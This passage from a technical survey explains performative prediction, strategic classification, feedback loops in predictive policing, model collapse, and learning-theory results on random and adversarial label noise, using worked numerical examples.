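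With a neutral source, there is only one sense in which a classifier can be the best in its family. With a responsive source there are two:

$$h_{\mathrm{PS}}\in\arg\min_{h}\,R_{D(h_{\mathrm{PS}})}(h)\qquad\qquad h_{\mathrm{PO}}\in\arg\min_{h}\,R_{D(h)}(h)$$

A classifier $h_{\mathrm{PS}}$ is performatively stable if no other classifier does better on the data that $h_{\mathrm{PS}}$ produces. The performative risk of a classifier is its probability of error on the data it produces, and a classifier $h_{\mathrm{PO}}$ is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk.

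Both of the clinic's options are stable. If the clinic starts with "no progression", 40% of the patients get worse, and the new records confirm that "no progression" is the better answer. If it starts with "progression", 70% get worse, and the new records confirm that choice instead. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. Only "progression" is performatively optimal, but a clinic that has always used "no progression" has no data to show this. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst can check stability with data from the deployed model alone. To check optimality, she would have to know how every other model would perform on the data it would produce.

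Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk of a new classifier $h$ into two parts, where $h'$ is the classifier now in use:

$$R_{D(h)}(h)=R_{D(h')}(h)+\big[R_{D(h)}(h)-R_{D(h')}(h)\big]$$

Making the first part small is learning in the ordinary sense. Making the second part small or negative is called steering, which means moving the population to where it is easier to predict. If the clinic switches from "no progression" to "progression", the first part is 0.60 and the second is −0.30. The new classifier fits the present patients worse, but its effect on the patients more than offsets the worse fit.

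This lowers the risk because risk counts only errors. If the clinic instead assigns a loss of 1 to every patient who gets worse, the average loss per patient is 0.40 for "no progression" and 0.70 for "progression", and the ranking reverses. With a neutral source, the classifier can't affect how many patients get worse, so the formula doesn't need to include their health.

### When repeated retraining settles down

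Engineers usually deal with changing data by retraining. They deploy a model, collect new data, fit the next model to them, and repeat. If the source of the data responds to each model, this process may never settle on a stable model.

Perdomo and his co-authors proved that it does under three conditions, each with its own constant. Let $\theta$ be the list of adjustable numbers in the model.

- Sensitivity, $\kappa$: if the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most $\kappa$ units. The theorem measures this movement by the Wasserstein distance, the average distance by which data points must shift to turn one distribution into the other.
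- Smoothness, $\beta$: if a data point moves by one unit, the slope of its loss as a function of $\theta$ changes by at most $\beta$.
- Strong convexity, $\gamma$: as a function of $\theta$, the loss is shaped like a bowl, and its slope rises by at least $\gamma$ per unit of distance.

If $\kappa<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one stable model $\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}$, and after $k$ rounds of retraining

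$$\lVert\theta_k-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert\le\Big(\frac{\kappa\beta}{\gamma}\Big)^{k}\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{\mathrm{PS}}\rVert$$

The proof compares two models over one round of retraining. Suppose they differ by a distance $r$. Their data then differ by at most $\kappa r$, so the slope of the average loss differs by at most $\beta\kappa r$ at any point. Because the average loss has a curvature of at least $\gamma$, this moves its minimum, which is the next model, by at most $\beta\kappa r/\gamma$. Each round therefore multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\kappa\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, retraining converges to the same model from every starting point. This happens when the population reacts weakly compared with how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum.

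In the pollster example, a published forecast $p$ leads to a vote share of $0.8-0.4p$. With squared error as the loss, $\gamma/\beta$ is 1, and the sensitivity is 0.4. If she publishes each result as her next forecast, she gets 60%, 56%, 57.6%, 57.0%, and so on towards 57.1%, with each result 40% as far from that limit as the one before. If voters reacted more strongly and the result were $1.1-1.2p$, the correct forecast would be 50%. But starting from 55%, she would get 44%, then 57%, then 41%, moving further from 50% with every poll.

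According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining may fail to converge if any one of the three conditions is missing. These conditions greatly restrict where the theorem applies. The error rate isn't a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so engineers have to train with a smooth substitute, such as the logistic loss with a penalty on large weights. A larger penalty increases $\gamma$, which makes convergence easier to guarantee but changes the stable model. The loss of a deep network isn't bowl-shaped either. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only a stable model, not necessarily a good one.

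### People who change their features at a cost

The theorem takes the response as given, whereas *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) derives it from what people want. The paper describes a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a classifier and wants it to classify Contestant correctly according to his original features. Contestant knows something about the classifier and may change his features before it is applied, but each change has a cost. He wants a favourable decision at the lowest cost. Unlike an opponent who alters inputs to cause errors, he doesn't care whether Jury makes a mistake.

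Suppose loan applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and only those with an original score of at least 50 will repay. The loan is worth 10 to every applicant, and raising the score by a point costs 1. If the lender sets the cutoff at 50, applicants who start between 40 and 50 raise their scores to 50 and get loans, so the lender is wrong about 10% of applicants. If the lender sets the cutoff at 60, only applicants who start at 50 or more find it worthwhile to reach it, and the lender makes no errors. But those who start between 50 and 60, who would have repaid anyway, spend on average half the value of the loan to get it.

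How well this works depends on how much it costs to raise the score. If it were free, like opening a savings account, everybody would clear any cutoff and the score would be useless. If a single point cost more than the loan is worth, hardly anyone would try to raise their score, and the classical model would be nearly correct.

The lender can work out the higher cutoff from old data because it knows the cost and therefore the response. With many features the calculation is harder. For "separable" costs, where the cost of a change is the difference between a term for the new features and a term for the old ones, Hardt and colleagues give efficient algorithms that come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible error. In general, finding the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always succeeds. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*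 (2026) shows that even finding a local optimum, a classifier that no small change can improve, is intractable in the worst case. This result assumes that a large family of local search problems is hard, as computer scientists believe.

These results assume that people understand the classifier and try to get a particular decision from it. A source can respond without either condition. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe drivers leaving a concert who all take the side road that a navigation system recommends. The road fills up and the prediction fails, although nobody tried to manipulate it. The patients in the clinic would also prefer the opposite of what happens to them.

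### What can be learned before deployment

Since learning is impossible if $D(h)$ can be arbitrary, the main results of Kirev and colleagues concern responses of a known form. In the form that they study most, called linear drift, the prediction changes the outcome and leaves the features alone. If $p$ is the original probability of a "yes" for someone with given features, the new probability is

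$$a_1p+a_2\ \text{ after the prediction "yes"},\qquad a_3p+a_4\ \text{ after the prediction "no"}$$

The clinic's patients show what Kirev and colleagues call the placebo effect, with $a_1=a_2=0.5$, $a_3=1$ and $a_4=0$. A pessimistic prediction raises a 40% risk to $0.5\cdot0.4+0.5=70\%$.

If the clinic knows these four numbers, it can estimate the performative risk of any classifier from old records by changing how much each mistake counts. A pessimistic prediction for a patient who stayed well counts as half a mistake, because the prediction would have made half of those patients ill. An optimistic prediction for a patient who got worse counts in full. Predicting "progression" for the whole group then has a corrected error of 30% (half of 60%), which is the error the clinic would see in use. The corrected error is still an average over independent examples, so the usual proofs apply to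 it. Kirev and colleagues conclude that every family of classifiers that is PAC-learnable with a neutral source is also learnable under linear drift.

The method minimises errors, so it has the same indifference to the patients' health as before. For a patient with original risk $p$, "progression" has a corrected error of $(1-p)/2$ and "no progression" an error of $p$. The method therefore gives bad news to everyone whose risk is above one third, instead of one half. The stronger the effect, the lower this threshold. In the experiments of Kirev and colleagues, accuracy rose to as much as 100% when the effect was strongest, because the method chose the prediction that makes itself true. (These experiments used one artificial data set and two real ones, on credit and income. The responses were simulated in all three.)

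Nobody knows the four numbers exactly. Suppose the clinic only knows that the effect of bad news on a well patient lies somewhere between 20% and 50%. "Progression" is the better prediction if the effect is 50%, but if it is 20%, "progression" is wrong for 48% of the group and "no progression" is better. More old records won't narrow this range, since nobody in them received a prediction. Kirev and colleagues show more generally that if the four numbers are known only to lie in intervals with a total width of $w$, then for any learning algorithm there is a case in which, with probability at least one half, the classifier it chooses is worse than the best one by at least $w/4$. Using the midpoints of the intervals keeps this gap to at most $w$ when data are plentiful.

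Knowing the response doesn't make retraining safe either. Kirev and colleagues retrained a model on the credit data with $a_1=0.8$, $a_2=0$, $a_3=0.48$ and $a_4=0.52$, and it kept switching between two classifiers. A group of borrowers with an original default risk of 50% shows why. If the model predicts default, the risk falls to 40%, so the next model predicts repayment. The risk then rises to 76%, so the following model predicts default again. Neither prediction is stable for this group, and each is wrong more than half the time.

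Their theorem for responses that also change the features needs further conditions. No kind of case may become more common by more than a fixed factor, and the change for a given feature vector may depend only on the prediction for that vector. The second condition excludes much strategic behaviour. For example, when applicants open savings accounts to get a loan, the number of people with accounts depends on how the lender treats people without them.

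When the form of the response is unknown, a guarantee has to rest on how many people respond and how much their data can change. Rodemann and colleagues prove such bounds for three settings. In the first, only the people in the training sample react. For example, a company might test a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco, retrain it on their altered routes, and want to know how well it predicts the traffic of people who have never seen it. In the second, the company releases the app and the whole population reacts too. In the third, the company keeps retraining the app after release, and the bound covers the total excess error over all rounds. The worst case is when the sample does what the app predicts and the population does the opposite, so the error measured before release greatly understates the error afterward.

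The response term in these bounds grows with the number of times the company retrains on the altered sample, and the growth is exponential if people are sensitive enough. Rodemann and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the first model, trained before anybody reacted, and using the later samples only to estimate how many people respond. In their German employment records, only 3.0% of the sample changed. If the population behaves like the sample, the share of the population that changes is below 3.2% with 95% confidence. The response term was still as large as 0.29, because the bound allows each altered record to have moved across the entire range of possible records.

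In a second study, with 41,585 people who had lost their jobs, Rodemann and colleagues simulated an agency that sends those at highest risk of long unemployment to job training. They varied the share sent to training from 1% to 50% and assumed that training always leads to a job. The permitted gap grew with this share, which they interpret as a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. This trade-off applies to a learner who knows nothing about how the data respond, but an agency that knew its training always worked could predict the outcome for everyone it trained.

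### Accurate predictions that nobody should want

Perdomo's result that a forecaster can always match her predictions to the outcomes holds when predictions affect outcomes but not features. This fits a health forecast based on age and smoking history, which the forecast can't change. Unlike the retraining theorem, the result allows outcomes to respond abruptly to predictions. In some American school districts, for instance, counsellors give extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed threshold, so a tiny change in the prediction can have a large effect.

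Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared-error loss, forecasts that pass a suitable set of checks against the outcomes are performatively stable. They can still be the worst possible. Suppose we change the earlier example, in which an event happens with whatever probability the forecaster announces, so that the true probability is one percentage point higher than announced for forecasts up to 50% and one point lower for those above. A forecaster who randomises between 50% and slightly more than 50% passes every check that varies continuously with the forecast, but her average squared error is about 0.25, the maximum here. If she always announces 0%, it is 0.01.

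*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes two hospital models whose accuracy can mislead because staff act on the predictions. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with them. If the follow-up works, those patients stay at home and the model appears to have been wrong. The other predicts which patients will die, and doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment from those with poor chances. If a patient then dies for lack of treatment, the model appears to have been right. An audit of accuracy alone would therefore favour the second model.

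### Feedback in police records

The best-known example of a classifier that shapes its own training data comes from policing. In 2016, the statisticians Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied PredPol, a program that tells police departments where to expect crime. Its algorithm grew out of a method for predicting seismic activity after an earthquake, according to Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias*. Lum and Isaac applied a published version of the algorithm to 2010 data on drug crimes in Oakland, California. According to Oakland North's *Critics say a predictive policing system could amplify racial bias in Oakland* (2016), the data showed 200 times more reported arrests in West Oakland and near International Boulevard than in other areas. Lum later explained, in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, that the data were actually a version of the police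 department's crime reports. The algorithm would have sent officers disproportionately to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

Police find more drug crime where they look for it, so officers who follow the program's recommendations will add to the record in the places that already have the most recorded drug crime. This feedback requires only that patrols affect the record, so it can occur even if the algorithm uses no data on race. PredPol told its critics that its algorithm uses none, according to The Markup (2021).

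Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analyse this mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In a simple version with two districts, a patrol finds a crime on 60% of visits to district A and 50% of visits to district B. Each day, the department sends one patrol to a district chosen at random, with probability proportional to the crimes already recorded there, starting from 50 in each. Dividing patrols in proportion to the true rates would give A 54.5% of them. But patrols find crime more often in A, and each crime they record makes future patrols there more likely. After about 31,000 patrols, the record will typically show around 12,600 crimes in A and 5,000 in B, and A will get 72% of the patrols. A's share continues to rise towards 100%, even though the crime rates in the two districts never change.

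Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the record whether or not a patrol is nearby. Suppose residents report an average of 0.6 crimes a day in A and 0.5 in B. A's share of patrols then settles at about 57%, which is much closer to 54.5% but still too high. Ensign and colleagues prove that reports reduce the feedback without removing it, and they propose removing it by giving less weight to crimes that officers find in places they visit often. If each find counts in inverse proportion to the chance of a visit, the record grows on average by 0.6 a day in A and 0.5 in B, regardless of where the patrols go.

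The policing example shows how a feedback loop can arise, but it doesn't measure an actual one. The mathematics is sound, and the assumption that patrols affect the record is hard to dispute for drug offences. It is less plausible for burglaries, which victims mostly report themselves. But Lum and Isaac's study involved no actual predictions, as The Markup points out, and so no patrols that followed them. The Markup adds that few independent studies of predictive policing software exist because the companies haven't released their raw data.

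The example also falls outside the basic theory of performative prediction, in which $D(h)$ depends only on the classifier in use. The police record depends on every earlier patrol, so two departments that use the same program today can have different data because they started with different records.

### Models trained on their own output

If people publish text written by a language model on the web and a developer collects it to train the next model, the previous model becomes part of the data source. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* that repeated this process over several generations. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and so on. The models got worse over the generations, which the researchers called model collapse. When they kept 10% of the original text in every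 round, the damage was minor.

Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse, and rare things disappear first. Suppose a phrase makes up one in 1,000 of the phrases in a language, and each model learns frequencies from 1,000 phrases that its predecessor produced. The phrase has a 37% chance of being absent from the first sample. If it is absent, the next model gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Sampling error also shrinks the spread of a measurement. If each generation fits a normal distribution to 100 draws from the previous one, the expected variance falls by 1% per generation, to 37% of the original after 100 generations.

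Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues objected in 2024 that nobody deletes the old data. In a linear model, if each generation's output replaces the data, the extra error grows in proportion to the number of generations. If the output is added to all the earlier data, including the original data, the extra error never exceeds about 1.64 times its first value. Experiments with language models and image generators were consistent with this.

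In 2025, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues showed that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can keep a model from improving as its training set grows. This result is compatible with the previous one, though it sounds like the opposite, because an error can remain bounded without falling to zero. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions of model collapse in the literature that year and attributed part of the disagreement to these differing definitions. The alarming version of collapse requires developers to throw away their original data, which they have no reason to do. The milder version, in which additional web text improves models less than it used to, is harder to dismiss.

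### How strong are the responses?

An engineer might accept all of this and still ignore it because she thinks most responses are too weak to matter. The generalisation guarantee partly supports this view. If deployment changes 1% of cases, the total variation term is at most 0.01, and a bank that tests a classifier on 10,000 examples already accepts a larger margin for sampling error.

There is also some evidence that predictions can have little effect even when their users want one. In 2023, Perdomo and three colleagues used nearly ten years of data to evaluate a system that warns Wisconsin schools about pupils at risk of dropping out. The system ranked pupils accurately by risk. It may have raised graduation rates by a single-digit percentage, but the researchers couldn't rule out that it had no effect.

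But a response that is weak on average can be strong for the people being classified. If bad news raises a patient's risk of illness from 40% to 70% and only one patient in 50 receives it, the overall rate of illness rises by 0.6 percentage points, which the clinic would probably never notice. Small effects can also build up through retraining, as with the two police districts, where a modest difference in crime rates eventually led to most of the patrols being sent to one district.

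The response is therefore worth measuring, but ordinary records are poorly suited to that. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats a prediction as a possible cause of the outcome and the deployment of a model as an intervention. This makes the difficulty a familiar one from medical research. If a clinic's classifier always gives the same prediction to patients with the same symptoms, researchers can't use the records to separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the symptoms. Often the predictions aren't recorded at all, as in the German employment data.

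The clinic could avoid this problem with an experiment that gives the pessimistic prediction to a random half of a group and withholds it from the other half. With the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the effect), it would need about 40 patients in each half to detect a rise from 40% to 70%, and about 4,200 in each half to detect a rise from 40% to 43%. A strong response can therefore be detected with few patients, though in this case no ethics committee would allow the experiment once the clinic suspected harm.

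Online platforms can experiment more easily. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe performative power, a measure of how much a platform can change people's behaviour through its predictions. In 2024, Mendler-Dünner, Gabriele Carovano and Hardt measured it for web search, using a browser extension that rearranged search results at random and recorded how the clicks changed. This gives a direct estimate of how much traffic a search engine can redirect by changing its ranking. For organisations that can't run experiments, Fybish and Susnjak propose a matrix for rating how strong a model's influence is and how serious the consequences would be. These ratings may help a hospital decide where to look first, but they are judgements and can't provide the number a guarantee needs.

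Even a good experiment measures only the response to the predictions it tested, so a clinic that wants to know what a different classifier would do needs a further assumption. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* assumes that people react to the prediction they receive, regardless of which classifier produced it. This assumption is often reasonable, and it lets the clinic apply what it learned from one classifier to another that gives the same kinds of predictions to different patients. It fails for the loan applicants, who studied the rule itself and changed their features before they received any prediction.

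## Errors in the training data, random and deliberate

A responsive source changes the objects that a classifier receives. Errors in the training data can do harm even if the objects stay the same, and the amount of harm depends on who or what chooses the errors. For the noisy channels that Biggio cites as a precedent, engineers can quantify the benefit of errors being random rather than deliberate.

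### What a noisy channel can carry

A sender protects a message by transmitting more bits than the message contains. The rate of a code is the number of message bits per transmitted bit, so sending every bit five times has a rate of 0.2. If each transmitted bit flips independently with probability 10%, much better codes exist. Shannon proved in 1948 that reliable communication is possible at any rate below

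$$1-H(0.1)\approx 0.53,\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The limit comes from counting. In a transmission of $n$ bits, about $2^{0.47n}$ patterns of flips are likely. Each codeword, the sequence that stands for one message, must be assigned about that many of the $2^n$ possible sequences, so there is room for about $2^{0.53n}$ codewords.

Now suppose an opponent chooses which 10% of the bits flip. Rare patterns matter as much as likely ones, because she will pick whichever pattern confuses the receiver. Any two codewords must therefore differ in more than 20% of their positions, or she could move one of them halfway to the other. The standard construction, named after Edgar Gilbert and Rom Varshamov, picks codewords one at a time and rules out every sequence within 20% of those already chosen. Each codeword rules out at most about $2^{0.72n}$ sequences, so the code reaches a rate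 of at least 0.28. With 1,000 transmitted bits, the sender gets about 280 message bits through, compared with 530 if the flips are random. (Nobody knows the best possible rate against the opponent, but it is below 0.47.)

A code can also survive more random errors than chosen ones. Some positive rate is possible with random flips as long as fewer than half of the bits flip, but with chosen flips the limit is a quarter. In a large code, two codewords picked at random differ on average in at most about half of their positions, so some pair differs in at most about half. An opponent who can flip a quarter of the bits can change one codeword in that pair into a string halfway between the two, and the receiver can't tell which one the sender transmitted.

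### Labels that flip at random

Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, studied the equivalent of Shannon's channel for training labels. Their example is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by searching everyone during a training period. The official sometimes misses a smuggler's stash, or arrests an innocent traveller because someone else hid contraband in the traveller's luggage. In their model, now called random classification noise, each label is wrong with the same probability $\eta < 1/2$, independently of everything else.

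Even a little noise of this kind ruins the strategy of discarding every rule that makes a mistake, since the perfect rule will soon appear to make one too. Angluin and Laird showed that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels works instead. As in the earlier calculation with mistyped digits, a rule's observed error is $\eta$ plus $(1-2\eta)$ times its true error. At $\eta=0.2$, true errors of 5% and 10% appear as 23% and 26%. The better rule still has the lower observed error, but the gap shrinks from 5 percentage points to 3.

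A smaller gap takes more examples to detect. To find, with probability $1-\delta$, a rule with true error at most $\varepsilon$ from a list of $N$ rules that includes a perfect one, it is enough to have

$$n\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2(1-2\eta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

For a million rules, $\varepsilon=3\%$ and $\delta=5\%$, this is about 39,000 examples as $\eta$ approaches zero and 108,000 at $\eta=0.2$, or 2.8 times as many. The learner needs only an upper bound on $\eta$ that is below one half, and Angluin and Laird show how to estimate one from the data.

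The bound is generous, and a direct comparison between the perfect rule and a bad one gives a much smaller number. The two rules contradict each other on at least a share $\varepsilon$ of the examples. On each of those, the recorded label sides with the perfect rule with probability 80%. The bad rule can come out ahead only if it wins at least half of these contests. For a given bad rule, that has a probability of at most

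$$\Big(1-\varepsilon\big(1-2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\big)\Big)^{n}\le e^{-0.2\,\varepsilon n}\quad\text{at }\eta=0.2$$

A union bound over the million rules then requires about 2,800 examples, compared with 561 if the labels were clean. So when a fifth of all labels are wrong at random, the learner needs about five times as much data but can still get arbitrarily close to the perfect rule.

Angluin and Laird show that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training data is computationally intractable in general. For one important class of logical formulas, however, they give an efficient algorithm that works at any noise rate below one half.

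Real clerks are more likely to mistype some digits than others. In the Massart noise model, named after the mathematician Pascal Massart, the probability of a wrong label can differ from object to object but never exceeds some $\eta$ below one half. The contest argument still works, because wherever the perfect rule and a rival disagree, the perfect rule is more likely to match the label. But the noise can now change the ranking of the other rules. Suppose rule A misclassifies 5% of all digits, and the clerk's error rate on those digits is 40%, while rule B misclassifies 2%, and the clerk makes no errors on those. A's observed error is then only 1 percentage point higher than the perfect rule's, while B's is 2 points higher, so A looks better than B even though it is worse.

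Algorithms that improve a rule step by step can fail to find the best one under these conditions. In 2019, Ilias Diakonikolas, Themis Gouleakis and Christos Tzamos published the first efficient method for linear rules that works for any distribution of feature vectors. It guarantees only that the rule will disagree with the recorded labels at a rate close to the upper limit $\eta$, even if the actual noise is mostly far lower.

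### When random flips defeat the algorithm

Random flips preserve the ranking by number of errors, but most learning algorithms minimise a smoother quantity. For some of these algorithms, even a small amount of random noise can be disastrous.

Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved this for a large family of boosting algorithms. Boosting combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, for example, chooses weights to minimise the average of the penalty $e^{-yF(x)}$, where $F(x)$ is the result of the vote and $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ for the two classes. The penalty for a misclassified example is slightly more than 1 if the vote was close, and it grows exponentially with the margin of the vote. The theorem covers every penalty that is convex and smooth and falls towards zero as the vote for the correct class grows.

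Their data set has just four examples, all of class $+1$, and each has two features:

- one at $(1,\,0)$
- two at $(\gamma,\,-\gamma)$
- one at $(\gamma,\,5\gamma)$

where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. Each feature casts one vote, so $F(x)=\alpha_1x_1+\alpha_2x_2$. The task is trivial, since the first feature is positive in every example and a classifier that uses it alone makes no mistakes.

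Suppose 10% of the labels are flipped at random, with $\gamma=0.01$ and AdaBoost's penalty. To classify the three small examples with any confidence through the first feature, the algorithm would need a weight $\alpha_1$ of around 110. Each flipped copy of the large example would then add about $e^{110}$ to the penalty. So the algorithm keeps $\alpha_1$ small and uses the second feature for the small examples. The example at $(\gamma,5\gamma)$ affects the second weight more than the two at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ combined, which have the opposite effect. The best weights are about 1.1 and 10.4, and the classifier gets both examples at $(\gamma,-\gamma)$ wrong. Its accuracy on the correct labels is therefore 50%, the same as random guessing.

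For every noise rate above zero, Long and Servedio find a value of $\gamma$ that has this effect. Two common remedies for overfitting, stopping the algorithm early and limiting the total weight, don't prevent it. More data wouldn't help either, because the calculation already uses the exact distribution of the noisy labels.

Many later papers blamed the convex penalty. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022) argue in *What killed the Convex Booster?* that the linear vote is at fault. Their booster also uses a convex penalty but can build other kinds of classifier, such as decision trees, and it learns the four examples perfectly at any noise rate below one half. When they restrict the same algorithm to linear votes, it fails as before. Long and Servedio had already pointed towards this explanation. A linear vote has to assign the large example a hundred times more confidence than the small ones,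 whereas a more flexible classifier could assign the same low confidence to all of them. Long and Servedio also noted that boosters of a different design tolerate random noise. The failure therefore requires a particular, though widely used, combination of penalty and classifier.

### Two worlds with the same data

With deliberate errors, there is a limit that no choice of algorithm can avoid. Valiant introduced the model of malicious errors in 1985. Chance still decides which examples go wrong, each with probability $\eta$, but an opponent may replace those with anything she likes, features as well as label. She knows the correct rule, the distribution and the current state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved that under very weak conditions on the family of rules, no algorithm can guarantee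 an error below $\varepsilon$ once

$$\eta\ge\frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For an error of 10%, the limit is 9.1% malicious examples.

The proof constructs two worlds that produce the same data. Suppose that 10% of the digits on cheques are vertical strokes with a crossbar. People in one country write sevens this way, people in another write ones this way, and the bank has to learn from its training set which convention its customers follow. The training set has 1,100 examples, of which the opponent controls about 100. About 100 of the 1,000 genuine examples are crossed strokes. In the first country these are labelled "7", and the opponent uses her 100 examples to add crossed strokes labelled "1". In the second country the genuine labels are "1", and she adds crossed strokes labelled "7".

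Either way, the bank receives 100 crossed strokes with each label, and nothing in the data shows which hundred is genuine. Any rule that reads crossed strokes correctly in one country misreads all of them in the other, which is an error of 10%. The two countries produce the same data when the opponent's share $\eta$ equals the genuine share $(1-\eta)\varepsilon$, and solving for $\eta$ gives the limit. An opponent who controls more than that can leave some of her examples honest. A larger sample doesn't help, because it contains crossed strokes of both kinds in the same proportion.

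If 9.1% of the labels were flipped at random, 91% of the crossed strokes would still carry the right label, and a few dozen of them would be enough to show which label that is. The opponent does more damage with the same number of errors because she puts them all in one place. She did the same with the codewords, when she altered a message so that the receiver couldn't tell which codeword had been sent.

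The bank could keep its total error to 5% in either country by tossing a coin for each crossed stroke, since it would then misread half of them. The limit of Kearns and Li, as given here, applies to classifiers that always give the same answer to the same input.

The result is a serious obstacle only for learners that need high accuracy from heavily corrupted data. Kearns and Li also prove that a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements on a large enough sample has an error of at most $\varepsilon$ whenever $\eta$ is below $\varepsilon/4$. An error of at most 10% can therefore be guaranteed with just under 2.5% malicious examples, and the unavoidable error is roughly proportional to the fraction of corrupted examples. Between $\varepsilon/4$ and the limit, a better algorithm may help, but it needs more and more data as the noise rate approaches the limit. According to *Noise-tolerant Learning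 Near the Information-theoretic Bound*, any algorithm needs at least on the order of $\varepsilon/\Delta^2+v/\Delta$ examples when the noise rate is $\Delta$ below the limit, where $v$ is the VC dimension. Going from one percentage point below the limit to a tenth of a point multiplies the first term by 100.

The tolerable share falls much further if the learner sees examples of only one class. Suppose a bank learns to recognise genuine cheques from genuine cheques alone. A cheque can have 100 possible features, and exactly one of them is required, but the bank doesn't know which. Each of the other 99 is missing from a few genuine cheques, and the cheques missing a feature make up 10% of the total. If an opponent adds forged cheques without the required feature until they make up about 0.1% of the examples, that feature is missing about as often as each of the others, and the bank can't tell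 which one is required. Forgeries labelled as such would have identified it, because all of them would lack it.

### An opponent who sees the whole collection

The clerk in an earlier example who falsified labels out of a grudge was stronger than Valiant's opponent, because he could look through the finished collection and choose which examples to change. Learning theorists call this nasty noise. Of the bank's 10,000 digits, 300 were crossed sevens. If the clerk relabels 150 of them as ones, the labels are evenly split and the bank can't tell which are right. He makes 3% of all digits undecidable by changing 1.5% of the examples. With malicious noise, chance picks which examples he can replace, so nearly all the genuine crossed sevens would remain. He would have to match their number with false ones, which means replacing 2.9% of all examples.

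The following table compares the four models when 5% of the examples are wrong. It assumes that some rule in the family is perfect and that the learner has unlimited data and computing time. The two lower figures are from *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) and apply to deterministic classifiers.

| Noise model | What decides which examples go wrong | What can change | Lowest error a learner can guarantee |
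| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random classification noise | Chance, with the same odds for all | The label | As close to 0 as desired |
| Massart noise (5% is the highest rate for any object) | Chance, with odds that depend on the object | The label | As close to 0 as desired |
| Malicious noise | Chance | Features and label | $\eta/(1-\eta)$ = 5.3% |
| Nasty noise | An opponent who has seen the sample | Features and label | $2\eta$ = 10% |

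Blanc and colleagues ask whether the difference between the last two rows grows when the learner has to finish in reasonable time. The answer depends on what the learner knows about the source. If an algorithm has to work for every distribution of feature vectors, any family of rules that is efficiently learnable with malicious noise is also efficiently learnable with the same rate of nasty noise. The guaranteed error rises by only about the amount in the table.

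If the distribution is known and fixed, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. For any number $r$, Blanc and colleagues construct a family of rules that an efficient algorithm can learn to high accuracy at some rate of malicious noise. With nasty noise at $1/r$ of that rate, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy. Like most of cryptography, the proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

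The difference arises because a malicious opponent can't delete a genuine example of her choice. The best she can do is cancel it by adding the same object with the opposite label. A learner that finds such a contradictory pair can use against her the fact that she made at least one of the two examples. A nasty opponent deletes the example and leaves no pair behind. For algorithms that ignore contradictory pairs, the two kinds of noise are nearly equivalent. These algorithms tolerate at least about half as much nasty noise as malicious noise, because a malicious opponent needs two corruptions to replace an example, one to cancel it and one to add another, while a nasty opponent needs only one.

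A learning algorithm can fail by chance, so engineers often run it several times on fresh data and keep the classifier that does best on a holdout set. Nasty noise also undermines this precaution, because if one opponent has seen and altered all the data, the holdout set is no longer independent of the classifiers it is used to test. Blanc and colleagues show that a more careful procedure can still raise the probability of success, which nobody had proved before for this kind of noise.

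### Does it help to hide the data?

In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Gregory Valiant (2024) show that a bank gains surprisingly little protection by hiding its collection of examples from an opponent who wants to corrupt it. They compare an adaptive opponent, who sees the sample before corrupting it, with an oblivious one, who can only change the distribution before the sample is drawn. Any algorithm that withstands the oblivious opponent can be made to withstand the adaptive one by collecting a much larger sample and running the algorithm on a random part of it.

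The adaptive opponent sees every example but doesn't know which ones the algorithm will use, so she can't exploit coincidences in that subsample. Similarly, if the sender and receiver on a noisy channel share a secret way of shuffling and masking the bits, an opponent who doesn't know it can do no more damage than by flipping bits at random. Subsampling achieves less, because the oblivious opponent still corrupts the data deliberately. She knows the distribution and the algorithm, and can still produce the two worlds with the crossed strokes, since that doesn't require seeing the sample.

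If the original algorithm needs $n$ examples, the proof requires a number that grows with $n^4$. For $n=1{,}000$, $n^4$ is a trillion, before other factors that depend on the accuracy and on how many possible values an example has. Blanc and Valiant nevertheless recommend that practitioners try subsampling.

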